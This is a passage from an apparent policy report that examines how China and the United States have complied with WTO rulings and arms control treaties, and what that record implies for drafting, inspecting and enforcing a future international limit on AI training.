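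Visits would also have to be much more frequent. A developer can complete a forbidden training run in a few months, so an inspector who came once in several decades would almost certainly miss it. The plants that destroyed chemical weapons are a better model, because the OPCW kept inspectors and instruments at them while they operated, including those on American military depots. This is close to the standing access that Scher and colleagues propose.

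The Chemical Weapons Convention and an AI agreement differ most in their stakes. Congress had ordered the destruction of most American chemical weapons in 1985, 12 years before the convention took effect, so the treaty largely committed the United States to what it already planned to do. By contrast, neither government has decided to give up advanced AI. A security exception would also do far more damage in an AI agreement, because companies that train the most capable models also sell computing to the American military, and a president could plausibly claim a security threat at almost any of their sites.

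Scher and colleagues rely on challenge inspections as one way to find hidden chips, but the Chemical Weapons Convention gives little reason to expect that governments would request them. A fixed yearly quota of short-notice visits might work better. New START let each side conduct up to 18 inspections a year without accusing the other of a violation.

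## China's commitments to the World Trade Organization

Dodge and Hochberg base their charge against China on trade agreements, not arms control. The most important is the one under which China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) on 11 December 2001. The WTO sets rules for most of the world's trade. A member that thinks another has broken them first asks for consultations, and if those fail, a panel of trade experts rules on the complaint. The panels publish their reasoning, so outsiders can check China's record on trade far more closely than its record on toxins.

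### What China promised

China asked in 1986 to rejoin the world trading system. The terms that WTO members approved in *Accession of the People's Republic of China* (2001) included Chinese promises that went well beyond the organization's ordinary rules.

Some of China's commitments included specific numbers or dates. China accepted a ceiling on every tariff. It agreed to cut its tariff on cars from 80–100% to 25% by mid-2006, and to remove tariffs on computers and semiconductors. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) listed the service industries that China would open further, including insurance, distribution, accounting, legal services and some telecommunications. China also agreed to end export subsidies on industrial goods as soon as it joined, and to stop taxing most exports.

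China also made promises about how the state would behave. Under Section 7(3) of the accession protocol, officials may not require a foreign company to hand over technology as a condition of approving an import or investment. Under Section 9.1, China must let market forces set prices. China promised in paragraph 46 of the WTO's *Report of the Working Party* that state-owned companies would buy and sell "based solely on commercial considerations". It also had to notify the WTO of its subsidies, so that other members could see which industries the state was helping.

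China largely kept its tariff promises. By its government's figures, the average tariff fell from 15.3% in 2001 to 9.8% in 2010. But a government can respect a tariff ceiling and still defeat its purpose, as China did with car parts. Its ceiling was about 10% for parts and 25% for whole cars, and Beijing added an internal charge that brought the total on many imported parts up to the whole-car rate. The United States, Canada and the European Community complained to the WTO in 2006 and won, and China withdrew the charge.

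### Disputes and rulings

Weihuan Zhou, in *The Impact of the WTO Dispute Settlement System on China*, counted 47 complaints against China up to 1 October 2021. Several governments often complain about the same policy, so these concerned only 34 separate matters. Of the 27 completed matters, the parties settled 15, and China changed its measures after a ruling in the other 12. Zhou, a trade lawyer at the University of New South Wales, calls this record impressive and better than those of the other main users of the system.

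He identifies one major failure. China had promised to let companies other than its state monopolies import books, recordings and films. After losing a case, it opened up everything except films, apparently because the state film companies resisted. It then gave American films more access to its market under a separate deal.

Some of the 27 cases are weaker evidence than the total suggests. China settled with Mexico over textiles and with Brazil over sugar, but neither side in either case published what China had changed. Zhou counts an EU complaint about technology transfer as implemented partly because of a China–EU investment agreement, which never came into force. Seven of the cases concerned extra duties on imports that China considered unfairly cheap or subsidised. After a ruling on such duties, China usually repeated its investigation and kept the duty in place meanwhile. It kept duties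 on American chicken from 2010 until February 2018.

China also gained time. Apart from the cases on those duties, every case that went to a ruling took at least three years from the first consultations to the change in China's rules, and the case on books and films took five. A government that loses a case owes nothing for the harm it did in the meantime. By the time Beijing dropped the charge on car parts, China's car industry was already the second largest in the world. Beijing later backed electric cars with large subsidies, which the ruling on car parts did not cover.

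A government can comply with one ruling and later bring back a similar policy. China lost two WTO cases over export taxes and quotas on raw materials, including rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets and many electronics. It removed the restrictions, although it valued them and most other members may still tax their exports. A year later, in 2016, the United States and the EU complained about similar restrictions on other raw materials, and China quickly removed those too. Since 2025 it has controlled rare earth exports through licences, citing national security.

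In Zhou's account, China weighed each ruling against its own plans and often used it to push through reforms it already favoured, so good faith alone doesn't explain the record. Ending tax rebates for chipmakers and subsidies for wind turbine manufacturers did little damage to either industry. The number of rulings China obeyed is therefore weaker evidence than it seems of what China would do if obeying required a large sacrifice, as it would under a limit on advanced AI.

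### The electronic payments case

The bank card dispute best illustrates how China can obey a ruling while the market stays closed. China required card payments in yuan to go through China UnionPay, a state-controlled network, and foreign networks such as Visa and Mastercard could handle only foreign-currency payments. The United States requested consultations on 15 September 2010, according to USTR's *Certain Measures Affecting Electronic Payment Services*.

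In July 2012 the panel upheld some of the American claims about UnionPay's privileges. ASIL's *The WTO Outlaws the Privileges of the Chinese Payment Services Giant* reports that China did not appeal and that WTO members adopted the ruling on 31 August. But the panel rejected the broader claim that UnionPay was a monopoly across the whole market, and the Chinese commerce ministry responded that the market was "already very open", according to the trade publication Electronic Payments International. The panel also rejected the broader claim that China had agreed to let foreign companies supply the service from abroad. A Chinese official concluded that they would have to set up subsidiaries in China, according to JD Supra's *WTO Panel Issues Report on China*.

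In July 2013 China told the WTO that it had complied, and the United States disagreed. China had withdrawn the rules that favoured UnionPay, but until June 2015 it had no procedure for anyone else to get a licence. Even then, Caixin Global's *Visa Seeks Direct Access to China’s Bank-Card Clearing Market* (2017) dated the real opening of the market to May 2017, around the time China promised the United States that it would let wholly American-owned companies apply. Visa applied that summer.

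Licensing has two stages. A company first asks the People's Bank of China, the central bank, for permission to prepare, and then has a year to prepare. It then applies for permission to operate, which the central bank and the financial regulator must both grant. American Express passed the first stage in 2018 and began operating in 2020, through a joint venture. Mastercard, also through a joint venture with a Chinese partner, got its first approval in February 2020 and its second in November 2023, according to Mastercard (2023). It processed its first domestic payment on 8 May 2024, almost 12 years after the ruling.

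Visa waited longest. In May 2026 President Trump raised its case with Xi in Beijing, and said afterwards that "for some reason, they were blackballed", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump urges Xi to allow Visa access to China payments market* (2026). The central bank approved its first-stage application on 13 October 2026, according to Xinhua's *China approves Visa subsidiary application to establish bank card clearing institution* (2026). Visa would be the first such company in China under full foreign ownership, according to Yicai Global's *Visa Wins Approval to Set Up China's First Wholly Foreign-Owned Bank Card* (2026). It must still prepare and apply again before it can clear payments in yuan.

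The approvals followed diplomacy more closely than they followed the ruling. American Express got its first approval during the trade war of Trump's first term, Mastercard a month after the two governments signed a trade deal, and Visa a few weeks after Xi's visit to Washington. Visa (2026) thanked the leaders of both countries. Officials may also have had ordinary regulatory reasons for some of the delay, since card networks handle sensitive data, but none appear in the public record.

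It is uncertain whether the wait itself broke WTO rules. The panel had ruled on UnionPay's privileges but had not ordered China to license anyone by a given date. The WTO's agreement on services requires regulators to answer a complete application within a "reasonable period of time", without specifying how long that is. Washington never asked a panel to decide whether China had complied. Zhou therefore lists the case as implemented, although the American company at the centre of it is still waiting. In the title of a 2014 article, the American law professor Timothy Webster called the way China carries out WTO rulings "paper compliance".

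### Subsidies, state companies and technology

USTR reports to Congress each year on China's compliance, and judges it much more harshly than Zhou does. In its report for 2024, USTR called China's record "poor" and accused the country of "violating, disregarding and evading" the rules, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Predatory Chinese Trade Practices May Require Extra WTO Responses, USTR Says*. The latest edition, *2025 Report to Congress on China’s WTO Compliance* (2026), again lists industrial plans, state-owned companies, technology transfer, subsidies and electronic payments among its specific concerns. The following October, a senior American trade official accused Beijing of targeting whole industries for global dominance, according to The Star's *US criticises China’s WTO compliance as industry groups mount complaints* (2026).

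China says it has fulfilled its accession commitments. Its commerce ministry (MOFCOM) rejected the American report in February 2024, objecting in particular to the phrase "economic coercion" for what it called lawful trade activity, according to Asia News Network's *US report ignores China’s role in global trade* (2024). Since 2023 the ministry has published its own annual report on American compliance. MOFCOM (2025) accused the United States of bullying and double standards.

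American and scholarly assessments differ partly because they use different criteria. Zhou counts what China did after complaints. USTR also judges whether China became the market economy that American officials expected. Katherine Tai, the Trade Representative, said in her statement on the 2024 report, quoted by USTR (2025), that China's state-directed approach "runs counter to the norms and principles embodied in the WTO". A country can violate a norm without breaking a rule, and China never explicitly promised to give up its economic model.

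Petros Mavroidis, a trade lawyer, and André Sapir, an economist, similarly argue in their 2021 book *China and the WTO* that the founders of the trading system took a liberal market economy for granted and so left many of their assumptions out of the written rules. In their view, governments then admitted China, a large economy that worked differently, without adequate rules on state companies or pressure to transfer technology. Mavroidis and Sapir recommend negotiating explicit rules on both.

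Zhou thinks governments have neglected the rules they already have. Nobody has ever brought a case under paragraph 46, on state companies, or Section 9.1, on prices, so the charge that China broke these promises remains an allegation that no panel has examined. A complainant would struggle to show, for example, that a Chinese steel company bought ore for political rather than commercial reasons, because the company's internal deliberations are secret.

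Another unclear clause led China to bring complaints of its own. Section 15 of the protocol let other members use a special method, unfavourable to Chinese exporters, to calculate anti-dumping duties. Part of it expired in December 2016. China held that the special method had to end that day, while the United States and the EU argued that only the burden of proof had changed. China dropped its cases against both before any ruling came out. Zhou, who studied the negotiating record, sides with China and concludes that the United States had agreed to a 15-year limit whether or not China became a market economy.

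The duty to report subsidies was much clearer, and China fell short of it. It filed its first notification in 2006 and left out local governments' subsidies until 2016. In 2021 WTO staff found that information on China's industrial subsidies was still strikingly inadequate, although China said it had made a full notification in 2019.

Technology transfer is harder to judge. American and European companies have long complained that officials or Chinese partners press them to share technology in return for market access. Section 7(3) prohibits officials from imposing that condition, but it does not stop a private partner from asking. If an official makes the demand orally, in a meeting about a permit, the company has no document to show a panel, and it has good reason not to complain. After the United States and the EU brought cases in 2018, China revised its regulations and passed a law that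 forbids officials to force transfers. China IP Law Update's *China Retains Priority Watch List Status in USTR’s 2026 Special 301 Report* (2026) notes that USTR still had concerns in spring 2026, when it kept China on its priority watch list for intellectual property. Zhou agrees that outsiders can hardly monitor compliance with the new law as long as China's review of foreign investments remains opaque.

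### Trade pressure without a written order

China has also restricted trade to punish governments for political decisions, sometimes without announcing the restrictions. In April 2020 Australia called for an independent inquiry into the origins of COVID-19. Over the following months China put heavy duties on Australian barley and wine, and its power plants and steel mills largely stopped buying Australian coal.

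China had published its duties on Australian barley and wine, and Australia challenged both at the WTO. China lifted the barley duties in August 2023 and the wine duties in March 2024, before either panel had published a ruling. By contrast, Zhou cites reports that officials imposed the coal ban through informal instructions to state-owned importers, without a formal decision. Chinese officials referred to environmental standards. Australia brought no case over coal, and the trade resumed in early 2023 after relations improved.

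Lithuania had a similar experience after it let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius in November 2021 with "Taiwanese" in its name. Beijing regards the use of that word as support for Taiwan's independence. Lithuanian exporters found that their country had disappeared from the Chinese customs system and they could not clear their goods. The European Commission also reported that China was pressing companies in other EU countries to drop Lithuanian parts. By the Commission's figures, Lithuania's exports to China fell by 80% in the first ten months of 2022 compared with a year earlier. China denied any boycott and said it followed WTO rules. The EU brought a WTO case, suspended it in January 2024 and let it lapse a year later, so no panel ruled on it.

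WTO members can complain about unwritten measures, but they must prove that the measure exists and that the government is responsible for it. The statistics on Lithuania make an innocent explanation very hard to believe, but they don't show who gave an instruction, or to whom. China's good record in completed disputes tends to leave out conduct like this, because governments mostly bring the cases they think they can prove.

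### How much of this was cheating

Most of the proven breaches were not cheating, if cheating means secretly breaking a treaty while claiming to keep it. China published its UnionPay rules, its export quotas and its charge on car parts. But it probably committed some of the breaches knowingly. Zhou thinks Beijing may have deliberately kept its monopoly on importing books and films and used the litigation to gain time for its own reforms. He expects it to keep putting domestic goals ahead of WTO rules when the two conflict, by unlawful means if necessary.

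Vague drafting explains much of what Americans most resent. China's promises on state companies and prices were loose enough for a state-led economy to comply formally, and the governments that wrote them have never tested how loose. The charge of cheating is strongest on the coal ban, the Lithuanian blockade and the pressure to hand over technology, where evidence is hardest to get and China denies the conduct. The WTO record therefore contradicts Dodge and Hochberg's picture of a state that simply ignores its commitments, but it supports a narrower worry that Beijing will honour the text and look for ways around it that leave no written evidence.

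### Wording an AI rule

The tariff promises are the best model for the wording of an AI rule because they gave a number and a date. Scher and colleagues propose a training limit in the same form, 10^24 FLOP. But an importer who pays a tariff knows at once if the rate is wrong, whereas detecting a breach of a training limit depends on inspections. The car parts case is also a warning, because a developer could split one large run into several that each stay under the limit and then combine the results. A rule would have to count such runs together.

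The payments case suggests that promises of access need deadlines and a default outcome if they are missed. If a government promised to admit inspectors under its national procedures, it could spend years on permits without refusing anyone. An AI agreement could instead set a number of days after which silence counts as consent. Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention already work much this way.

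A forbidden training run takes only months, so an AI agreement would need much faster remedies than the WTO's. An order that barred only future training would let the developer keep the model. The agreement would have to let the other side suspend its own limits within weeks, and it would have to require the offender to delete the model.

Governments could deal with unwritten instructions by making each state responsible for results. If the rule were that no one on a state's territory may train a model above the limit, Beijing could not defend itself by saying it had issued no order, as it could over coal. Washington would be equally responsible for American companies that it does not own, and would need laws strong enough to control them.

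## The United States and World Trade Organization rulings

By Zhou's count, China changed its measures after every WTO ruling against it in cases concluded by October 2021, though sometimes late or only in part. The United States has openly left several lost cases unresolved for years, and it has kept the WTO's appeal court from working since December 2019. American officials also maintain that no court may judge what a state does for its security. That claim would matter a great deal in an AI agreement, since both governments treat advanced AI as a security issue.

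### How a dispute runs

The United States pushed for the WTO's dispute system. Under the WTO's predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a losing government could block a ruling. The United States therefore often punished trading partners on its own judgement, using Section 301 of its Trade Act of 1974. Brewster and Chilton, in *Supplying Compliance*, describe the WTO system of 1995 as a compromise in which the United States got rulings that a loser could not block, and the Europeans and Japanese got a ban on unilateral punishment.

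Once a panel has ruled, either side may appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, which has seven seats and hears each case in groups of three. WTO members adopt the final ruling unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. The loser then usually has up to about 15 months to comply. If the winner thinks the loser has not complied, it can go to a compliance panel, and arbitrators can then set a yearly monetary limit on its retaliation, which normally means raising tariffs. Brewster and Chilton hold that a state may keep its policy and accept the retaliation, but other trade lawyers think the state still has a legal duty to change the policy.

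### How often the United States complied

Brewster and Chilton started with the 113 complaints that governments had filed against the United States by the end of 2011. They merged duplicates and removed the cases that the United States had won or settled or was still fighting, which left 37 losses. By early 2012 the United States had fully complied in 24 of them, or 65%, on average almost three years after the first complaint. It had done nothing in three of the other 13.

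The best predictor of non-compliance was whether Congress had to change a law. If it did, the estimated probability of non-compliance was 42 to 63 percentage points higher, depending on the model. Any estimate from 37 cases is rough, but the effect is plausible because passing a bill through both houses is harder than withdrawing a tariff, which a president can do alone. An AI agreement would need a good deal of legislation.

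*The effectiveness of the WTO dispute settlement system* (Reich, 2017) takes a wider count and puts compliance across all members at about 80%. When the loser of a case won't comply, the winner can request permission to retaliate. Of the 38 such requests between 1995 and 2015, 26 targeted the United States, six the European Union and none China. The American figure is somewhat inflated, because eight of the 26 concerned a single law, which Congress repealed in 2006. China had also joined later and lost far fewer cases, and in 2020 the United States did ask to retaliate against it over farm subsidies. Even so, more than a third of the complainants that beat the United States sought permission to retaliate.

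### Paying Brazil over cotton

In 2002 Brazil complained that American subsidies were pushing down the world price of cotton. A panel largely agreed in 2004. The United States then adjusted some programmes and ended another, which had paid out nearly $3.9 billion since 1991. In December 2007 a compliance panel found these changes insufficient. Because tariffs on American goods would also have hurt Brazilian manufacturers, arbitrators took the unusual step of letting Brazil retaliate above a certain threshold by suspending American patents and copyrights. According to the Congressional Research Service, Brazil announced retaliation of up to $829.3 million for the year starting in April 2010.

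That month the two governments agreed that the United States would pay $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers until Congress next rewrote its farm law. The United States stopped paying in October 2013, after about $496 million. The 2014 farm law moved American cotton growers from the main support programmes to subsidised insurance. In October 2014, the United States paid another $300 million and tightened its export credit guarantees. In return, Brazil gave up its right to retaliate and promised not to challenge American cotton support while the farm law lasted.

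Good Authority's *Why the deal to pay Brazil $300 million* describes the yearly payments as a fee "for the privilege of continuing to subsidize its own farmers". That description is fair to the 2010 deal but less fair to the 2014 one, since Congress had made real changes by then. Those changes did not last, because in February 2018 Congress put cotton back into the main support programmes under the label "seed cotton".

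### Antigua and online gambling

Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean state of about 100,000 people, complained in 2003 that American laws shut out its online betting companies. The case depended on the American list of service commitments, which opened "other recreational services (except sporting)" to foreign suppliers. In April 2005 the Appellate Body held that this phrase covered gambling, though American negotiators had almost certainly not intended it to. It accepted that a state may ban remote gambling to protect public morals, but found that the United States had not shown that it applied its ban evenly, since a federal law appeared to let American companies take remote bets on horse races.

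The United States missed its April 2006 deadline. Antigua claimed losses of $3.443 billion a year, and the arbitrators awarded $21 million a year. Washington kept its gambling laws and set out to withdraw its commitment, which WTO rules allow if a government compensates the affected members. USTR's *Statement on Internet Gambling* argued that the withdrawal would make the dispute "moot". Raja's *DSB authorizes Antigua sanctions in US gambling dispute* reported that in January 2013 WTO members authorised Antigua to suspend American intellectual property rights worth up to $21 million a year. Antigua had not used that right by June 2014, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Bark But No Bite* (2014). Its government said in January 2025 that a settlement might take "another generation", according to Jamaica Observer's *Antigua believes another generation will be needed to settle WTO dispute*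 (2025).

Brewster and Chilton found no statistically significant link between American compliance and the size of the complainant's market, so the general record does not show that the United States makes deals only with countries that can hurt it. But Brazil's threat clearly brought about the 2010 deal, and China could threaten far more than Brazil did. Money would be a poor remedy in an AI agreement, though, because China could hardly accept a yearly payment in return for letting American companies train models above the limit.

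### A court without judges

WTO members appoint Appellate Body judges by consensus, so one government can block an appointment. The Obama administration refused a South Korean judge a second term in 2016, and the Trump administration blocked every appointment from 2017. Judges left as their terms ended, and by December 2019 only one remained, too few to hear an appeal. The last judge left a year later.

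USTR's *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020) sets out the American reasons. USTR accused the judges of taking longer than the 90 days the rules allow, deciding cases after their terms had ended, reviewing facts when they had authority only over law, and treating their own past decisions as binding. It also accused them of inventing obligations, for example by making it harder to treat Chinese state-owned companies as arms of the government when calculating subsidies. USTR saw no democratic legitimacy in "a rule imposed by three individuals sitting in Geneva".

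Some of the United States' complaints about the Appellate Body are right. The rules limit appeals to 90 days without exception, and many took longer. Defenders blame a lack of resources and vague treaty texts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization’s (WTO’s) Appellate Body*. IELP Blog's *Statement on USTR Report on the Appellate Body* (2020) is harsher, arguing that the United States has lost more cases than any other member and is itself the chronic rule-breaker. Losing often does give the United States a motive to disable the court, but that doesn't make its complaints false.

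The United States' refusal to fill the court's vacancies is harder to defend than its complaints about the court. The rules require members to fill vacancies as they arise. On 24 November 2026 Colombia, on behalf of 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that members start filling them, and the United States refused again, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). American diplomats cited 56 examples of overreach and would not let the court resume while members discussed reform. The United States can point out that a consensus rule entitles any member to refuse.

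The blockade also lets a country escape a panel's ruling by appealing it. Members cannot adopt a ruling while an appeal is pending, so the loser can appeal to the empty court and leave the case there indefinitely. The winner then gets no right to retaliate. The United States appealed in this way after a panel found in 2020 that its tariffs on Chinese goods broke WTO rules. China did the same in 2023 after losing a case over its own retaliatory tariffs. But China, unlike the United States, has joined an interim arrangement under which the EU and others settle appeals among themselves by arbitration.

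If an AI agreement required both governments to approve its inspectors or arbitrators, it could stall in the same way without either one withdrawing. A default would help, such as keeping inspectors in their jobs until the governments agree on successors.

### The security exception

Article XXI of the GATT lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action relates to nuclear materials or to arms and military supplies, or is "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The United States argues that "it considers" also applies to these three conditions, so that a state alone judges whether its action qualifies.

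In April 2019, a WTO panel ruled for the first time on whether panels can review a country's security measures. Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory towards Central Asia after the conflict of 2014. It argued, with United States support, that the panel could not review a security measure. The panel decided that it could determine for itself whether an emergency existed and whether Russia had acted during it. It let Russia define its own essential interests in good faith, required only a plausible connection between those interests and the restrictions, and ruled for Russia on that basis.

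In 2018 President Trump imposed tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, citing national security, and China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey challenged them. American lawyers told the panels that the national security exception in trade rules was "self-judging" and "non-justiciable", according to MLex's *WTO panels find US steel and aluminum tariffs illegal* (2022). In December 2022 the panels rejected this argument and found that there had been no war or comparable emergency. The American case was weak because the tariffs had also hit close allies. The Biden administration had also used the tariffs to make the EU and others accept limits on how much metal could enter free of the extra duty, according to Johnson (2022), in *WTO Panel Finds Against US Section 232 Tariffs, USTR Slams Findings*.

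USTR (2022) answered that the United States had held for over 70 years that the WTO could not review security measures, and that it did not intend to remove its steel and aluminum tariffs. The United States then appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members. The appeal put the cases on hold indefinitely, according to the law firm Wiley's *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports*. In 2025 Trump raised both tariffs to 50%.

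### The emergency tariffs of 2025

In 2025 Trump declared America's trade deficits a national emergency and used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 to put tariffs on imports from most countries. China had complained to the WTO that February about an earlier emergency tariff on Chinese goods, and the United States replied that the WTO could not review security matters.

Three lower American courts ruled against the emergency tariffs in 2025, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the 1977 law does not authorise tariffs. *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall* (Wiseman, 2026) reported that the government had to refund importers. Trump then imposed a 10% tariff on imports worldwide under a law that allowed it for only 150 days, until 24 July. The administration went back to Section 301 to replace it, and by June had proposed new tariffs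 on sixty economies, according to the Atlantic Council's *Can Section 301 effectively replace IEEPA?* (2026). Brazilian goods now face two Section 301 duties, of 25% and 12.5%. At the November meeting the United States objected to Brazil's request for a panel, which WTO rules let it do only once.

The Supreme Court was enforcing an American statute, and WTO law played no part in its decision. When Congress approved the WTO agreements in 1994, it barred private parties from suing over breaches of them. This weakens Dodge and Hochberg's argument that American courts would hold American firms to an AI agreement, because courts would do so only if Congress wrote the agreement's limits into domestic law and let someone sue or prosecute.

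As of late 2026 the United States remains a member of the organisation and continues to follow some WTO procedures. At the November meeting it was still reporting on its progress in a steel case that Japan brought in 1999. In October the WTO's General Council ended a two-day meeting without a decision on reform, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

### Does China invoke security in the same way?

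China cites national security freely at home, most recently to justify its licences on rare earth exports. At the WTO, however, it has accepted that panels may review security claims, and it called the steel ruling "objective and just", according to Third World Network. There seems to be no published ruling that depended on a Chinese security defence, so nobody knows whether Beijing would accept losing such a case. It has mostly been the complainant, and a complainant has reason to favour review.

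Three days after the steel ruling, China filed a WTO complaint against American export controls on advanced chips, the hardware that an AI agreement would limit. The United States gave its usual response that the WTO was not the place to discuss national security.

### A self-judged exception in an AI agreement

Almost any breach of an AI agreement could pass as a security measure. If the text contained an exception worded like Article XXI, and the American reading prevailed, either government could train a model above the limit or turn inspectors away without breaking the agreement. A government that used the exception would not give the other side the several months' notice that comes with withdrawal, and it would keep benefiting from its rival's restraint in the meantime.

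The simplest answer is to leave the exception out, so that a government with an overriding security need has to withdraw openly. Washington may not accept that, since administrations of both parties have defended its position on security. Alternatively, each side could judge its own security needs, but a government using the exception would have to announce it in advance, name the site and accept an end date, and the other side could immediately take an equivalent step. This would need no court, but a few such exchanges could restart the race that the agreement was meant to stop.

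Leaving an exception out of a treaty might not stop a country from creating one for itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention contains no right to refuse a challenge inspection on security grounds, but Congress gave the president that power.

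## American withdrawal from the ABM and INF treaties

The United States has openly withdrawn from two arms control treaties with Moscow, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2019, each time under the treaty's withdrawal clause. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. China was not a party to any of the three treaties, but its officials often cite the American withdrawals to criticize the United States.

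### Limits on missile defence

The ABM Treaty of 1972 limited defences against long-range missiles. Each superpower relied on the threat of retaliation to deter a nuclear attack, so if one had built a shield that could stop most incoming missiles, the other would have had reason to build many more to get through it. Under the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), neither side could defend its whole territory. Each could have two sites with up to 100 interceptors apiece, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. A 1974 protocol cut this to a single site. Both sides also promised not to develop or test defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers.

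The ABM Treaty gave neither side a right to inspect the other. Each side watched the other with its own satellites and other sensors, and promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or hide things from them. A joint commission discussed doubts about compliance. These arrangements were enough to expose one large breach. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's edge, facing outward, and in 1983 American satellites found the Soviet Union building one deep in Siberia, near Krasnoyarsk. Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space, but in 1989 it admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle it. The United States stayed in the treaty throughout the dispute.

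The United States announced its withdrawal from the ABM Treaty on 13 December 2001 without accusing Russia of a breach. In *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, President George W. Bush (2001) argued that the treaty kept the country from developing defences against missiles fired by terrorists or "rogue" states. Either party could leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its "supreme interests". It had to describe those events, but ASIL's *Proposed Missile Defenses and the ABM Treaty* notes that each party could apparently judge for itself whether they met the test. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* reprints the American notice, which cites the spread of weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles to other countries and groups, and calls relations with Russia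 cooperative. The threat from states was plausible, since North Korea had fired a long-range rocket over Japan in 1998, but the terrorist threat was a weaker argument because the attackers of September 2001 had used airliners.

In *Letter dated 13 December 2001 from the Permanent Representative*, Sergey Lavrov (2001), then Russia's ambassador to the United Nations, circulated President Vladimir Putin's reply. Putin accepted that the treaty gave the United States the right to leave but called the decision mistaken. He said Russia had turned down repeated American proposals to withdraw jointly, and warned against leaving a "legal vacuum". He also said the withdrawal did not threaten Russia because Russia and the United States, unlike the other nuclear powers, had long been able to get through missile defences. PBS (2001) reported that China, one of those other powers, also opposed the American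 missile shield.

The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect on 13 June 2002, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. The next day Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty on long-range missiles that had never entered into force. But the two countries had just signed another treaty to cut their deployed warheads, so the new arms race that critics feared did not start immediately. The United States put its first interceptors in Alaskan silos in 2004, and by the end of 2017 it had 44 in Alaska and California. In 2018 Putin presented new nuclear weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as Russia's answer to American missile defence. Trump's planned Golden Dome system would put interceptors in space, which the ABM Treaty prohibited. Russia and China have jointly condemned the plan, according to Averre's *Trump’s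 Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem* (2026).

### One Russian missile

In the 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach most of Western Europe, and from 1983 the United States stationed missiles of its own there. In the INF Treaty of 1987, the two governments agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional, and never to have any again. Both could still put missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft. By May 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, according to the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, and more than two thirds of these were Soviet.

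The INF Treaty's inspections were the most intrusive of any nuclear treaty until then. The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) counts 851 inspections by the United States and 540 by the Soviet Union and its successors over 13 years. Each side could also keep up to 30 inspectors permanently at one missile plant in the other country. These inspection rights ended on 31 May 2001, although the missile ban had no end date.

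American intelligence agencies believe that Russia began secretly developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s. The INF Treaty allowed each side to test ship- or aircraft-launched missiles at any range from a fixed launcher on land. The agencies say Russia disguised the programme by first testing the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to ranges well over 500 kilometres, and then from a mobile launcher to ranges under 500 kilometres. Each kind of test looked lawful by itself, and the United States took years to establish that both involved the same missile.

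The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* traces how slowly the American case against Russia developed. Russia began testing the disputed missile in 2008. American officials told Congress of their concerns in late 2011 and raised the matter with Moscow in May 2013. The State Department publicly accused Russia of a violation in July 2014. Some members of Congress suspected that the Obama administration had kept quiet to protect New START, which the Senate was considering in 2010. The administration replied that it did not know until later in the test series that the missile was for use on land. Russia had deployed the missile by the end of 2016.

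Inspections might not have caught the missile even if they had continued. Inspectors visited sites that a government had declared, or had once declared, and the permanent teams watched for ballistic missiles, not cruise missiles. Still, it would be unwise to let inspections under an AI agreement end while its limits continue, as happened under this treaty.

Russia denied the charge throughout. It acknowledged the 9M729 only after Washington named it in November 2017, and then said the missile's longest flight had covered less than 480 kilometres. It also accused the United States of breaking the treaty, saying that launchers at an American missile defence site in Romania could fire cruise missiles. In January 2019 Russian diplomats offered to display the 9M729 if the Americans showed that those launchers could not be converted. Washington refused because displaying the missile would not show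 how far it could fly, and demanded that Russia destroy it.

The United States never published its data on the missile tests, so outsiders cannot fully check its finding that Russia violated the INF treaty. But this charge was much more specific than the one it made about Chinese toxin research. The United States gave Russia the names of the companies that built the missile and the coordinates of the tests. NATO's members accepted the American conclusion.

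### Chinese missiles outside the treaty

In December 2017 the Trump administration still officially supported the INF Treaty, and a senior diplomat called it a pillar of international security. On 20 October 2018, Trump announced that the United States would leave, citing Russia's violation of the treaty and China's absence from it. Because China was not a party, it was free to build the missiles that the United States and Russia had given up. It had built large numbers of them, many able to reach American bases in Asia.

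Mark Esper's *Statement From Secretary of Defense Mark T. Esper on the INF Treaty* (2019) blamed the withdrawal entirely on Russia's "sustained and repeated violations". But on the same day, according to Shannon Bugos's *U.S. Completes INF Treaty Withdrawal* (2019), Esper told reporters that a missile of the range the treaty banned would be important in the Pacific because of the distances there. FDD's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2021) argued more directly that China's military modernisation had created a need for missiles the treaty prohibited.

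Critics thought China was a poor reason to leave the INF Treaty. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the INF Treaty* called it "an obviously bad trade" to upset the nuclear balance with Russia in Europe in order to widen an already large American advantage over China. The United States could already put conventional missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft. Ground-launched missiles would also need land within range of their targets, so Washington would have to persuade Asian allies to host them.

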